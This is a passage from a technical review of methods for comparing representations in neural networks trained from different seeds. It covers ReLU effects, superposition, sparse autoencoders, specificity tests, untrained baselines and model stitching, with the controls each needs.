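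Counting nonlinear layers is now mainly of historical interest as a method. It is a crude measure of how different two representations are, as Liang and colleagues acknowledge. A single ReLU between two networks with matching pre-activations can make a mapping look as if it needs one or more nonlinear layers, and the count does not distinguish this from a case where the networks computed different patterns. The zippering transform tests whether the ReLU is the cause.

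### How far this applies to the 2015 networks

Li and colleagues took both the inputs and the targets of their mappings after ReLU, so the loss in the idealised example could have affected both. It could also have affected their one-to-one matching. If two units have a correlation of 0.5 before ReLU, the formula for $r(\rho)$ gives a correlation afterwards of 0.43 for units that are active half of the time and 0.27 for units that are active 10% of the time.

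Working backward, conv4's average one-to-one correlation of 0.34 would correspond to a correlation before ReLU of about 0.41 if units were active half of the time, and about 0.58 if they were active 10% of the time. These figures are only illustrations, since real pre-activations aren't exactly normal and an average correlation doesn't convert exactly. Still, ReLU could have hidden a good deal of similarity in conv4 if its units were rarely active. If deeper layers are also sparser, the linear score could fall with depth even if the networks shared just as much there as in the early layers.

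The same caution applies to the correlations above 0.5 that Kapoor and colleagues report for deeper layers. In the idealised case, a linear mapping between post-activations reaches a correlation of only 0.49 when the mix is large and the units are active for a quarter of the inputs, even though the units match perfectly before the ReLU. A linear correlation of about 0.5 is therefore consistent with almost any amount of shared content, unless we know whether it was measured before or after the ReLU and how often the units are active.

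However, ReLU can't explain everything about the 2015 mappings. The dense mapping for conv4 did worse than single partners on the same post-activations, so estimating the effect of ReLU would require a better fit.

The zippering effect may also not carry over to the networks of Li and colleagues, which had ReLU units and no noise. The networks of Thobani and colleagues had softplus units and noise. Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues found the same advantage for pre-activations with ordinary ReLU, which partly addresses this difference. But the AlexNet copies of both Thobani and Sagastuy-Brena learned without labels, while those of Li learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The task could affect how much copies agree. Noise during training may matter as well, since it could discourage a network from relying on fine details that another copy would not learn.

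#### The missing experiment

A direct test on networks like those of 2015 is still missing. This would mean training several copies of AlexNet with ReLU on ImageNet labels from different seeds, then comparing them layer by layer before and after ReLU. The linear mappings should be exact ridge fits, scored on held-out images. For each layer, the test should also measure how often the units are active and how well A's pre-activations, after being mapped and passed through ReLU, predict B's outputs. Untrained copies would provide a baseline.

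This would take little computing by current standards. If the linear fit for conv4 is close to perfect before ReLU and poor after it, most of the mismatch that Li and colleagues found there came from where they measured and how they fitted the mapping. If the fit is also poor before ReLU, the activation function in that layer is not the main reason for the mismatch. The networks may then have learned different patterns, or they may share patterns that even an exact linear mapping between pre-activations can't recover.

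## The same features mixed differently across units

Superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has units, can prevent even an exact linear mapping from revealing shared features. A feature is a pattern the network detects, such as a dog's ear or a car wheel, and most features are absent from most images. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which set out the idea, describes small networks with 40 units that had to process 100 features. As the features became rarer, more units responded to several unrelated features, until every unit did.

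To see how this affects a comparison, suppose two networks each store three features in two units, and no two features ever appear in the same image.

| Feature in the image | Network A's units | Network B's units |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Feature 2 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Feature 3 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |

Within each network, each of the three features produces a different pattern of responses, so both networks represent all three. Their second units match exactly, since both respond to features 2 and 3. But B's first unit responds to features 1 and 2, and no unit in A does. If the features are rare enough to be nearly uncorrelated, this unit has a correlation of 0.5 with each of A's units, and the best weighted sum of the two explains only a third of its variance. Yet A's units determine its value exactly, because it equals $|a_1 - a_2|$, the absolute difference between their responses.

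A rotation mixes only as many patterns as there are units, so a linear mapping can undo it. When there are more features than units, a linear mapping generally can't separate them. A nonlinear function can, but only if few features are active at once. If features 1 and 2 appeared together in the example, A would respond just as it does to feature 3.

### How mixing lowers the matching score

Longon and colleagues worked out the effect on one-to-one matching. Suppose both networks compute the same $F$ features, and let $Z$ be the table of their values on $M$ images, with at most $K$ active features in each row. Every unit is a weighted sum of features:

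$$Y_a = Z A_a, \qquad Y_b = Z A_b.$$

The mixing matrices $A_a$ and $A_b$ have $F$ rows and $N$ columns, one column of weights per unit, and superposition means that $F > N$. Now scale all units to the same variance, and assume that the features are uncorrelated and equally strong. The correlation between unit $i$ of one network and unit $j$ of the other is then the entry $G_{ij}$ of the matrix $G = A_a^\top A_b$, and the matching score is

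$$s = \frac{1}{N}\max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{N} G_{i,\pi(i)},$$

where $\pi$ runs over all one-to-one pairings. Finding this maximum is an assignment problem. The features themselves have dropped out of the formula. The score depends only on how the two networks mix them, and it reaches 1 only if both use the same mixtures.

Take a unit in A that carries a single feature, and a unit in B that mixes this feature equally with others, $n$ in all. Their correlation is $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.58 for three features. Longon and colleagues stop there, but the consequence for the 2015 experiment is easy to work out. Four features give exactly 0.5, the threshold for a partner in that experiment, so an equal mix of five or more falls below it even if the two networks share every feature. (An uneven mix can stay above 0.5 if one feature dominates.)

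If two units are equal mixes of $n$ features each and share $s$ of them, their correlation is $s/n$. For example, two units that each mix five features and share two have a correlation of only 0.4.

Some low scores of this kind do reflect a real difference between the networks. In another example from the same paper, A's units combine features 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on, while B's combine 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on. With equal weights, the best pairs have a correlation of 0.5. If features 1 and 2 affect only one unit in A, and affect it equally, nothing later in A can distinguish them, whereas B keeps them separate.

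### When the features can be recovered

With fewer units than features, many combinations of features could have produced the same activations. Sparse recovery picks the combination with the fewest active features. Longon and colleagues use a standard result from compressed sensing, the theory of reconstructing sparse signals from few measurements, to say when this gives the right answer. The mixing has to roughly preserve the length of every sparse row of feature values $z$:

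$$(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2 \le \lVert zA\rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2, \qquad \delta < \sqrt{2}-1 \approx 0.41.$$

The condition is stated for rows with $K$ active features, but it has to hold for $2K$, because two such rows can differ in up to $2K$ places and the mixing must not turn them into the same activations. If both networks meet the condition and the recovery is exact, the recovered features are the same up to order and sign, and matching them gives a perfect score.

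*Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) extended the theory to linear regression and to common measures of geometry. If two networks each randomly mix the same $n$ features into $m$ units, these scores fall to about $m/n$ when $m$ is much smaller than $n$. For regression, this happens because A's units span only $m$ of the $n$ dimensions of feature space, so a random mixture in B has on average $m/n$ of its squared length in those dimensions. If 384 units stored 1,536 features, a linear mapping would explain about 25% of the variance, and a unit's best single partner in the other network would have a correlation of only about 0.08 with it.

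Recovering the features takes far fewer units than predicting them linearly. Recovery becomes possible at roughly $k\ln(n/k)$ units, up to an unknown constant factor, where $n$ is the number of features and $k$ is the number active at a time. For 1,000 features with 8 active at a time, that is about 39 units. A linear mapping between two such layers would explain about 4% of the variance, even though both layers represent all 1,000 features. With three times as many units, it would explain 12%.

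Liu and colleagues also simulated networks that shared only some of their features. A pair with partial overlap and mild compression could score higher than a pair with identical features and heavy compression. Similarity scores could therefore decline with depth just because deeper layers store more features per unit.

But independent random mixing is a pessimistic assumption. In the ImageNet networks of Kapoor and colleagues, single units recurred across seeds more than arbitrary directions did, so the features can't be mixed independently in the two copies. The theory shows how large the effect of superposition could be, and experiments are needed to measure its actual size.

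### Toy networks with known features

Longon and colleagues first tested the idea on artificial data with 64 features, each active in about 10% of the examples. They trained small networks to compress the 64 values into 8, 16 or 32 units and then reconstruct them. Errors on the most important feature counted about nine times as much as errors on the least important one.

In these networks the weights connect features to units directly, so they show which features a network stores and where. Copies trained from different seeds shared many features, and copies with more units shared more. But they mixed the shared features differently across units. When units were compared by their weights on the shared features, almost every unit had a correlation below 0.5 with its best counterpart.

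They then trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on each network's activations. An SAE rewrites a layer's activations $x$ as a longer list $z$, in which most values are zero, and rebuilds the activations from it:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training makes $\hat{x}$ as close to $x$ as possible, using only the activations and not the true features. If training goes well, each entry of $z$ follows one feature.

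For the networks with 16 and 32 units, the two SAEs' features matched much better than the units did under soft matching. With 32 units, where both copies stored nearly all 64 features, the score was close to 1. With 8 units, the SAE features matched worse than the units did. Longon and colleagues suspect that the two smallest networks had too few features in common. They may also have had too few units for the SAEs to recover the features. With $n = 64$ features and an average of $k = 6.4$ active, the recovery threshold $k\ln(n/k)$ is about 15, just below 16 units but well above 8. This threshold is only a rough guide, since a network that ignores some of the features has fewer to recover.

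### The test on ResNet-50 and a vision transformer

For the realistic test, Longon and colleagues trained pairs of ResNet-50 networks and pairs of ViT-B/16 vision transformers on ImageNet from different seeds. They fitted SAEs to an intermediate and a deep layer of each network and compared them on the 50,000 validation images.

The SAE features matched better than the units in the deep layer of ResNet-50, but worse in the intermediate layer. In the transformer, the SAEs improved the match in both layers, and more in the deep one. The names of the ResNet layers indicate that the activations came from just before a ReLU. If so, the SAEs can't have repaired the loss that ReLU causes in that layer.

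An SAE has more outputs than the layer has units, and its outputs are sparser, which might change the score by itself. As a control, the researchers replaced one of the two SAEs with an untrained one of the same design. This control is rather easy to beat, because there is no reason to expect a trained SAE's features to match random mixtures. SAEs trained on two untrained networks would be a harder control to beat, since any match between them would come from the images, the architecture and the SAE training.

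#### Why the intermediate layer got worse

Longon and colleagues think the two ResNet layers differ in how much they use superposition. Deep layers detect complex patterns that occur in few images, and rare features are the easiest to store in superposition. The intermediate layer may have simpler features that already have units of their own. An SAE would then have little to separate, and its errors would outweigh its benefit.

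But reconstruction error could also hide superposition. SAEs never reconstruct the activations perfectly, and two SAEs make different errors. If the units of a layer already match fairly well, as they tend to at moderate depth, separating the features may improve the match less than the errors reduce it. The match could then drop even if the intermediate layer has a good deal of superposition.

One could test this by matching the two copies' reconstructions $\hat{x}$ unit by unit, instead of their original activations. If the reconstructions match about as well as the originals, lost information isn't the main reason for the drop. If they match much worse, the SAEs are too inaccurate to support conclusions about superposition in that layer.

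The improvement in the deep layer is also indirect evidence, because nobody knows the true features of ResNet-50. Longon and colleagues acknowledge that the SAEs may have constructed new representations that happen to match better. Still, this is the most direct evidence so far that superposition hides some of the similarity between two copies of a convolutional network.

### Rewriting only the source network

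Linear regression needs an SAE only on the network used to predict the other. If B's units are the mixtures $ZA_b$, and an SAE on network A recovers $Z$, the regression only has to find the weights $A_b$. In the two-unit example, B's first unit is the sum of features 1 and 2.

The ridge regressions of Longon and colleagues mostly agree with this. A's SAE features generally predicted B's units better than A's own units did, in both the toy and ImageNet networks. When the researchers also replaced B's units with SAE features, prediction was worse than with no SAE at all, except in the toy networks with 32 units. They suggest that the errors of the two SAEs add up, and that the second SAE may introduce spurious features as extra targets. Replacing only the source network's units with SAE features also improved predictions of activity in the human visual cortex, by 13.9% for ResNet-50 and 3.5%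 for the transformer in the person whose results they present in full.

The one-sided result is easier to interpret than the matching of two SAEs because the target, B's units, stays the same. A better prediction therefore means that A's layer contained information about those units that the linear mapping did not use, which supports the explanation that the mapping was too simple. It is weaker evidence that superposition was the reason, because an SAE also gives the regression many new nonlinear predictors, which could help in other ways. An untrained SAE also provides such predictors, so it is a more useful control here than in the matching.

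The same caution applies more strongly to a larger test by Liu and colleagues, who compared layers of DINO and CLIP models, two kinds of vision encoder with different training goals. In most comparisons, one model's SAE features predicted the other model's activations better than the first model's raw activations did. But the researchers trained the two SAEs jointly, partly to reconstruct each model's activations from the other model's features. A nonlinear mapping trained for this purpose should beat a linear one whether or not the models use superposition.

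### Whether an SAE finds the same features twice

All of this assumes that an SAE finds the features a network has. If it did, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this on language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, giving each SAE the same data in the same order and changing only the seed for its starting weights.

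Each SAE feature has a set of encoder weights, which detect it, and a set of decoder weights, which give its direction in activation space. Paulo and Belrose matched the features of two SAEs one to one, once by encoder weights and once by decoder weights. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. About 42% of roughly 33,000 features were shared in Pythia 160M, a small language model, and 30% of roughly 131,000 in the larger Llama 3 8B.

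SAEs overlapped more when they were trained longer and less when they were larger. SAEs with an L1 penalty were more consistent than TopK SAEs, the type used in the ResNet-50 experiments. Even among nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the features in a given SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these features had a clear meaning, so they weren't simply noise.

This limits what we can conclude when a feature in one network's SAE has no match in the other's. Suppose A's SAE has a feature for dog faces and B's SAE has none. Network B may still detect dog faces, since a second SAE trained on A might have missed them too. The better match in ResNet-50's deep layer is less affected, because differences between SAE runs would normally lower the match between two networks, not raise it.

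Training two SAEs on network A from different seeds and matching their features gives a ceiling against which to judge such scores. If the two SAEs score 0.6 against each other, a score of 0.55 between A and B is nearly as high as the method allows, even though it is well below 1.

#### What the unstable features are

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, looked more closely at the features that fail to reappear. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of the language model GPT-2. They called a feature stable if at least 95% of the other SAEs had a similar one, and unstable if at most 5% did. About 52% of the features were stable and 10% unstable. With more training, the unstable share fell at first, then levelled off at around 8%.

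Removing the unstable features barely affected the reconstruction, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as of the stable ones because the unstable features were less active. Individual unstable features rarely reappeared from one SAE to the next, but the subspaces they spanned were much the same.

A synthetic test on data built from 100 known features, 20 of them in a single plane, showed how this can happen. The 80 features outside the plane reappeared in almost every SAE, but the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. When 20 directions are crowded into two dimensions, many other sets of directions work almost as well, so each SAE learns a different set.

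An unmatched SAE feature may therefore be missing from the other SAE or just arranged differently there. Li and colleagues asked the same question about units, and similar remedies apply, such as comparing the subspaces that groups of features span and giving more weight to the features that contribute most to the reconstruction. These results come from a language model, though, and nobody has shown that the same share of features is unstable in a ResNet.

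### Stable dictionaries for vision networks

SAEs for vision models have the same problem. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) trained SAEs repeatedly on several vision models, including the convolutional network ConvNeXt. On DINOv2, a vision transformer, the matched features of two TopK SAEs had an average cosine similarity of only 0.54, compared with 0.71 for SAEs trained with an L1 penalty.

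To make SAEs more consistent, they restricted the directions that features can take. They grouped the activations into 32,000 clusters and required each feature's direction to be a weighted average of the cluster centres, with a small margin for deviation. This raised the similarity on DINOv2 to 0.93, with almost no loss in reconstruction quality.

Brzozowski and Chung (2026) found in *Ablating Archetypes* that the restriction wasn't the cause. All runs of the archetypal SAE had started from the same cluster centres, so their feature directions were identical before training. The table gives the average distance between two runs' matched features, where 0 means identical.

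| Type of SAE | Starting directions | DINOv2 | Pythia 160M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Random | 0.433 | 0.200 |
| Archetypal | Same cluster centres | 0.243 | 0.170 |
| Ordinary | Same cluster centres | 0.068 | 0.112 |

An ordinary SAE with the shared start was more consistent than the archetypal one. When both types started from random directions on Pythia, the archetypal SAEs converged about half as fast, and after 50 million tokens the distance between runs was 0.35, compared with 0.17 for ordinary SAEs. The DINOv2 test used only pictures of rabbits, so the numbers may not hold for a broader set.

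A shared start doesn't work for comparing two networks, because cluster centres from network A are points in A's activation space and have no meaning in B's. Computing B's centres from the same groups of images would build in, before training, the correspondence that the comparison is meant to test for. *Aligned Training* (2026), also by Brzozowski and Chung, describes a method that doesn't need a shared start. It ties each feature's encoder weights to its decoder weights, which made SAEs with different seeds agree more.

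Features can also match in direction but differ in effect. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tests whether matched features from two SAEs have the same effect on DINOv2's output. The share of pairs that passed rose from layer 6 to layer 11. If convolutional networks behave similarly, SAE matches in their deeper layers may deserve more trust.

### One dictionary for several networks

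One can train a single set of features for both networks instead of matching two sets afterwards. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) did this in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* for the final layers of three vision models: DINOv2, SigLIP and a ViT classifier. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all three share the same 6,144 features. Each training step encodes the activations of one randomly chosen model and uses the resulting feature values to reconstruct the activations of all three, so each feature has to represent roughly the same pattern in every model.

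When one model's activations were encoded in the shared features, they explained some of the variance in the other models' activations. More than 1,000 features were active about equally often in all three models, though not necessarily on the same images. On average, only 27% to 34% of a feature's activations in one model coincided with activations in both others. The features that were active together most often tended to contribute most to the reconstruction. Some features were active only in DINOv2, such as one for lines that converge towards a vanishing point.

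Thasarathan and colleagues also compared the shared features with those of SAEs trained on each model separately. Only 23% to 38% had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.5. Even separately trained SAEs miss many of each other's features, so joint training may have found shared patterns that the separate SAEs missed. It may also have produced compromises that fit all three models but are not natural features of any one of them.

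These three models differ in their training goals and none of them is convolutional, so we can't tell from the result how much two ResNets trained from different seeds share. One could test this by training a universal SAE on the same layer of two such ResNet-50s and measuring how well one network's encoded activations reconstruct the other's on held-out images. The SAE could then be compared with an exact linear mapping and an ordinary nonlinear network, both trained on the same images as the SAE. If the SAE clearly beat the linear mapping and came close to the nonlinear network, a set of shared sparse features would account for most of what the linear mapping misses. If the nonlinear network did much better than the SAE, the two ResNets would share something that these sparse features don't capture.

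## Testing whether a good fit means the same computation

A flexible mapping can produce a good match even when the two networks compute different things. Suppose a nonlinear mapping predicts network B's conv4 from network A's conv4 and explains 80% of the variance. If the same kind of mapping predicts B's conv4 nearly as well from A's conv2, or from an untrained copy of A, the 80% is poor evidence that the two networks compute the same things in conv4.

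### Keeping different layers apart

A mapping class has high *specificity* if it aligns the same layer across networks and still keeps different layers apart. Thobani and colleagues measured this by fitting each class of mapping between all the layers of all their AlexNet copies. For layer $i$ of one copy, let $a(i)$ be its average dissimilarity to the same layer in the other copies, and $b(i)$ its average dissimilarity to all the other layers. The silhouette score of the layer is

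$$s(i) = \frac{b(i) - a(i)}{\max\big(b(i), a(i)\big)}.$$

It is near 1 if the same layer in another copy is much closer than the other layers are, and 0 if it is no closer. Both very strict and very free mappings can score badly, as these invented figures show (dissimilarity here is 1 minus the share of variance explained):

| Mapping | Variance explained, same layer | Variance explained, other layers | Silhouette score |
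|---|---|---|---|
| Too strict | 20% | 5% | 0.16 |
| About right | 90% | 50% | 0.80 |
| Too free | 92% | 80% | 0.60 |

The real results followed this pattern. Soft matching had low specificity because even the same layer looked different in two copies of the network. The seven-layer network aligned corresponding layers about as well as the activation-aware transform did, but it also made different layers look more alike. The transform was the most specific of the four methods, and ridge regression was slightly less specific than the seven-layer network. So a stricter mapping isn't automatically more specific. In recordings from mice and brain scans of people, soft matching was again less specific than ridge regression.

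When $a$ is smaller than $b$, the silhouette score equals $1 - a/b$, so it depends only on their ratio. A mapping that explains 99% of the variance for the same layer and 95% for the others scores 0.80, although it barely separates them. Reporting $a$ and $b$ alongside the score would show how small the difference is. Using the score also assumes that different layers should look different, but neighbouring blocks in a ResNet have a lot in common because each block adds its result to its own input.

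A simpler test is to check whether each layer of A gets its best score with the corresponding layer of B. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, ran this test on the eight blocks of ten ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different seeds, where guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The corresponding block scored best 96% of the time with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between images in one layer with those in the other. It scored best 92.5% of the time with the error of a linear least squares fit, and only 19% of the time with the Procrustes distance.

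The Procrustes result looks inconsistent with that of Kapoor and colleagues, who found that layers at similar depths matched best under Procrustes alignment. But Balogh and Jelasity's formula does not scale the layers to the same overall size, so a layer with small activations may appear close to every layer it is compared with. This lack of scaling, rather than the use of rotations, may explain the inconsistency.

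### Whether a linear fit can pick out the right model

Avitan and Golan (2025) asked a related question about whole models in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*. Will the model that generated the data also fit the data best when every candidate may use a linear mapping?

Their data came from THINGS, a collection of 1,854 photographs of objects. In its odd-one-out task, people see three photographs and choose the one that fits least well with the others. To predict these choices from a vision model, Avitan and Golan took the activations $X$ of its final representational layer, applied a linear mapping $W$, and computed the similarity of every pair of images:

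$$S = XWW^\top X^\top.$$

The predicted probability that people choose image $a$ from $a$, $b$ and $c$ is then

$$p(a) = \frac{e^{S_{bc}/T}}{e^{S_{ab}/T} + e^{S_{ac}/T} + e^{S_{bc}/T}},$$

so $a$ is the likely choice if $b$ and $c$ are similar. The constant $T$ sets how random the choices are.

Avitan and Golan fitted $W$ for each of 20 vision models to 4.5 million human choices. They then set $T$ so that each model's simulated choices were as variable as people's, which agree with the majority 67.8% of the time. They used each model in turn to generate artificial choices, then fitted a new $W$ from scratch for all 20 models, including the one that had generated the data. They counted how often that model predicted held-out choices best, running 600 simulations at each of 18 data sizes.

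With 20 candidate models, guessing would identify the true one 5% of the time. The linear mapping identified it less than 20% of the time when fitted to a few thousand choices, and less than half the time with 100,000. The rate then levelled off and was still below 80% with 4.2 million choices. Giving every model the same number of features (its top 500 principal components) did not help. With 30 candidates, the rate levelled off near 70%.

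The errors were also systematic. One model, a ResNet-50 trained by OpenAI to match images with captions, often predicted the data best even when another model had generated them. The true model was harder to identify if fitting it to the human choices had changed its geometry a lot. Less flexible mappings made the true model easier to identify but predicted the human choices less well.

These percentages don't carry over to comparisons of units, because each human choice is a noisy pick from three options, while a layer gives hundreds of exact values per image. Avitan and Golan describe an earlier study by Han and colleagues (2023) that used exact activations, in which linear regression with held-out data correctly identified most of the architectures, but not all. The problem is probably milder for units, and it can be detected with a control that predicts B's layer from A and also from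 several networks that should match less well, such as ones with a different design or training task. A's lead over those networks is better evidence of convergence between copies than A's score alone.

### Untrained networks as a baseline

The most basic of these comparisons uses an untrained network. Its random filters keep much of the information in an image, and ReLU turns that information into hundreds of nonlinear functions of the pixels. A regression can often use these to predict another network's units fairly well. If trained A explains 45% of the variance in B's layer and an untrained copy of A explains 30%, most of the 45% is not evidence that the two networks learned the same things.

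Kapoor and colleagues compared untrained copies of the networks with each other, which shows how similar two networks are before training. When the mapping is flexible, predicting trained network B from untrained network A is a better comparison, because it measures how much of B the mapping can reproduce from random features.

An untrained network can also be too weak a baseline, because many units in a deep untrained network may hardly vary from image to image. A network trained on the same images with random labels is a stronger baseline because it has learned something about the images.

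### Stitching two networks together

All the tests so far compare activations. Stitching instead tests whether one network can work with the other's activations:

1. Freeze the weights of both networks.
2. Run an image through A up to layer $\ell$.
3. Pass the result through a small *stitching layer*, usually a 1 × 1 convolution like the mapping layer of Li and colleagues.
4. Feed the output into the layers of B that come after layer $\ell$.
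5. Train only the stitching layer, then measure the accuracy of the combined network on test images.

The *stitching penalty* is the increase in error compared with B alone. Task loss matching trains the stitching layer to classify images correctly or to reproduce B's predictions. Direct matching instead fits the stitching layer to B's activations by least squares and uses the upper half of B only to measure accuracy. It is therefore the same linear mapping as in the earlier tests, scored by accuracy instead of variance explained.

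#### Results by layer

Lenc and Vedaldi introduced the method in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (2015), published the same year as Li and colleagues' experiment. They stitched the lower layers of three other networks into AlexNet. One was trained on ImageNet, one on Places (a collection of scene photographs), and one on a mixture of both. The table gives the error on ImageNet, which was 43% for AlexNet alone.

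| Stitched at | ImageNet network | Mixed network | Places network |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| conv2 | 46% | 46% | 47% |
| conv3 | 46% | 47% | 50% |
| conv4 | 46% | 49% | 54% |
| conv5 | 50% | 52% | 65% |

With a stitching layer, AlexNet could use another ImageNet network's conv4 and its error rose by three percentage points. Without the layer, the error was above 99%. Li and colleagues, however, found partners for only 8% of the units in conv4. The two experiments also differ in other ways. The ImageNet network had a slightly different structure, so it was not a retrained copy. Lenc and Vedaldi also fitted their mappings before ReLU, at least in the equivariance experiments, because they had found mappings harder to learn after it.

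Two papers applied stitching to retrained copies in 2021. In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) compared two ways of fitting the stitching layer, task loss matching and direct matching. With task loss matching, stitched ResNet-20 networks were nearly as accurate as the originals at most layers. Accuracy was lowest, at 80% of the original, when the networks were stitched after the first convolutional layer, whereas matching units usually works best at the first layer. Direct matching did clearly worse and failed completely at several layers, but it worked well in the middle of ResNet-20 and at almost every layer of a simpler ten-layer network.

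They got the most stable results by starting task loss matching from the least squares solution. In their view, this avoided the difficulty that had led Li and colleagues to exclude the deeper layers from further analysis.

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, described two extremes that closely resemble the two explanations of the mismatch. Every training run produces its own incompatible internal representations in the "snowflakes" scenario, while all successful networks learn roughly the same ones in the "Anna Karenina" scenario. They stitched pairs of networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different seeds, using several convolutional designs and a vision transformer, and found penalties close to zero at every layer tested. The same held for copies trained on separate sets of images. The penalty was high when the lower half was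 untrained, especially at later layers, so the stitching layer could not have just learned the task from random features.

Lower layers trained on 25,000 images even improved a network trained on 10,000. If the two networks had learned different kinds of features, the one trained on fewer images should have worked poorly with the other's better features.

### When stitching misleads

These results seem to favour the explanation that one-to-one matching was too simple, but there are two objections. The stitching layer may learn part of the task itself, and the upper half of B may need only a small part of what the lower half computes.

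#### Different layers and different information

In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) found that late layers of one network worked even when stitched into much earlier layers of another. They had expected each layer to stitch well only with a few nearby ones. Either late layers keep far more detail about the image than researchers had assumed, or stitching can succeed without that detail.

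Balogh and Jelasity's results support the second possibility. When they used task loss matching and chose the layer with the highest stitched accuracy, they picked the corresponding block in another ResNet-18 only 35% of the time. Within a single network, they picked the block itself only 64% of the time. The 64% figure is less bad than it sounds, because many pairs of layers reached nearly full accuracy and small differences probably decided which came first. But this also means that stitched accuracy can hardly be used to distinguish these layers.

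To find out why, they trained a detector for each layer to distinguish B's normal activations from abnormal ones. In most cases, the detector could separate the stitched activations from B's normal ones almost perfectly. The stitching layer had found unusual inputs that happened to make B's upper half give the right answers. When direct matching reached high accuracy, however, the activations looked normal.

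Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, stitched together networks that could not have had the same information. They trained one network to recognise plain patches of colour and another to recognise greyscale handwritten digits. Then they stitched the lower layers of the colour network into the digit network, using only colour patches to train and test the stitching layer. The stitched network was 100% accurate whichever layer they stitched at, higher than the digit network's 99% on digits.

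They also ran the test without the first network. They generated one random vector for each class, added noise to produce many examples, and fed these into a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Accuracy was below 5% at the first two residual blocks, 97% at the third and 100% at every later block.

This can happen just before the final classifier. If a layer has 512 units and there are ten classes, the examples of each class may all lie close to their class average. Ten random averages in 512 dimensions are almost certainly linearly independent, so a linear mapping can send each one to any point, including one that B assigns to the correct class. Any lower half that separates the classes can therefore give a good fit, whatever information it used to separate them.

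The examples show that successful stitching in late layers, where classes form clusters, is weak evidence that retrained copies compute the same things. Neither paper shows that the copies compute different things. Successful stitching is stronger evidence in early layers on ImageNet, where stitching random clusters failed, but Smith and colleagues trained the stitching layers only briefly and think longer training might have worked.

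#### Using only part of a layer

The upper half of B may also not use much of its input. The final classifier of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 turns 512 values into ten class scores, and the predicted probabilities depend only on the nine independent differences between those scores. Stitching at that point therefore tests only nine of 512 directions, and A could differ from B in the other 503 without changing any prediction.

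Bansal and colleagues consider this an advantage. Adding 1,000 random values to a layer lowers CKA, but a stitching layer can just discard them. That is desirable when testing whether B can do its job with A's features, but stitching is less useful for finding out whether A has a feature that B lacks, because a rare feature may hardly affect accuracy.

Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025) prove in *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* that a close geometric match between two layers limits the extra error from stitching them, if the upper half of B can't change its output too abruptly. But a small extra error doesn't imply a close geometric match.

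### Controls for stitching

The most useful control is direct matching, which fits the stitching layer to B's activations without using labels, so the stitching layer can't learn the task. A study can then report both the stitched network's accuracy and the share of variance in B's activations that the stitching layer explains. If the accuracy is high but the share is low, B's performance depends on only part of the activity in its matched layer, and the match covers at most that part.

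Direct matching can fail because least squares concentrates on the directions with the most variance, while B may depend on a direction with only 1% of it, such as one that separates cats from dogs. A poor fit in that direction barely affects the squared error but greatly reduces accuracy. Task loss matching is still informative in such a case. Balogh and Jelasity point out that its failure can be evidence that two layers are *not* functionally similar, because it fails even though it can use unusual activations. A badly trained stitching layer could also cause the failure, so that must be ruled out first.

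A second control tests how much the stitching layer can learn. Smith and colleagues stitched a network to itself with every label shifted by one, so that a picture of a 7 counted as an 8. This worked well, especially in later layers. Running the same test on the layer being studied shows whether the stitching layer can reassign classes there. If it can, its success with the correct labels is only weak evidence that the two networks compute the same thing.

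Another test is to compare the networks on images from a single broad category. *Dogs aren't Cars*, a winning entry in a 2026 challenge on comparing representations, points out that CKA mixes agreement about categories with agreement about single images. When the test set has many categories, agreement about categories dominates the score, and any two competent classifiers look alike. Restricting the images to dog breeds revealed differences between architectures that did not show up on the wider set. The same restriction would help with linear fits. For stitching, one can at least check whether the combined network makes the same mistakes as B.

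#### Inputs that one network cannot tell apart

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, developed a control that tests whether two networks are insensitive to the same changes in their input. For each training image, they start with random noise and adjust it until A's activations at layer $\ell$ are almost the same as for the image. They train the stitching layer on these artificial inputs, with B's responses to them as the target, and test it on ordinary images. If B is insensitive to the same differences as A, it responds to the artificial input much as it does to the original image, and the stitching layer learns a useful mapping. If B is sensitive to a difference that does not affect A, its responses to the two inputs differ, and the stitching layer learns a mapping that is wrong for ordinary images.

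A test of this used ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. One lower half came from a network that had learned to classify images by a coloured pixel planted in each one, and its accuracy was close to chance without the pixel. With ordinary stitching, this network still scored as highly similar to a normal one in the deep layers. With the artificial inputs, the similarity fell to chance.

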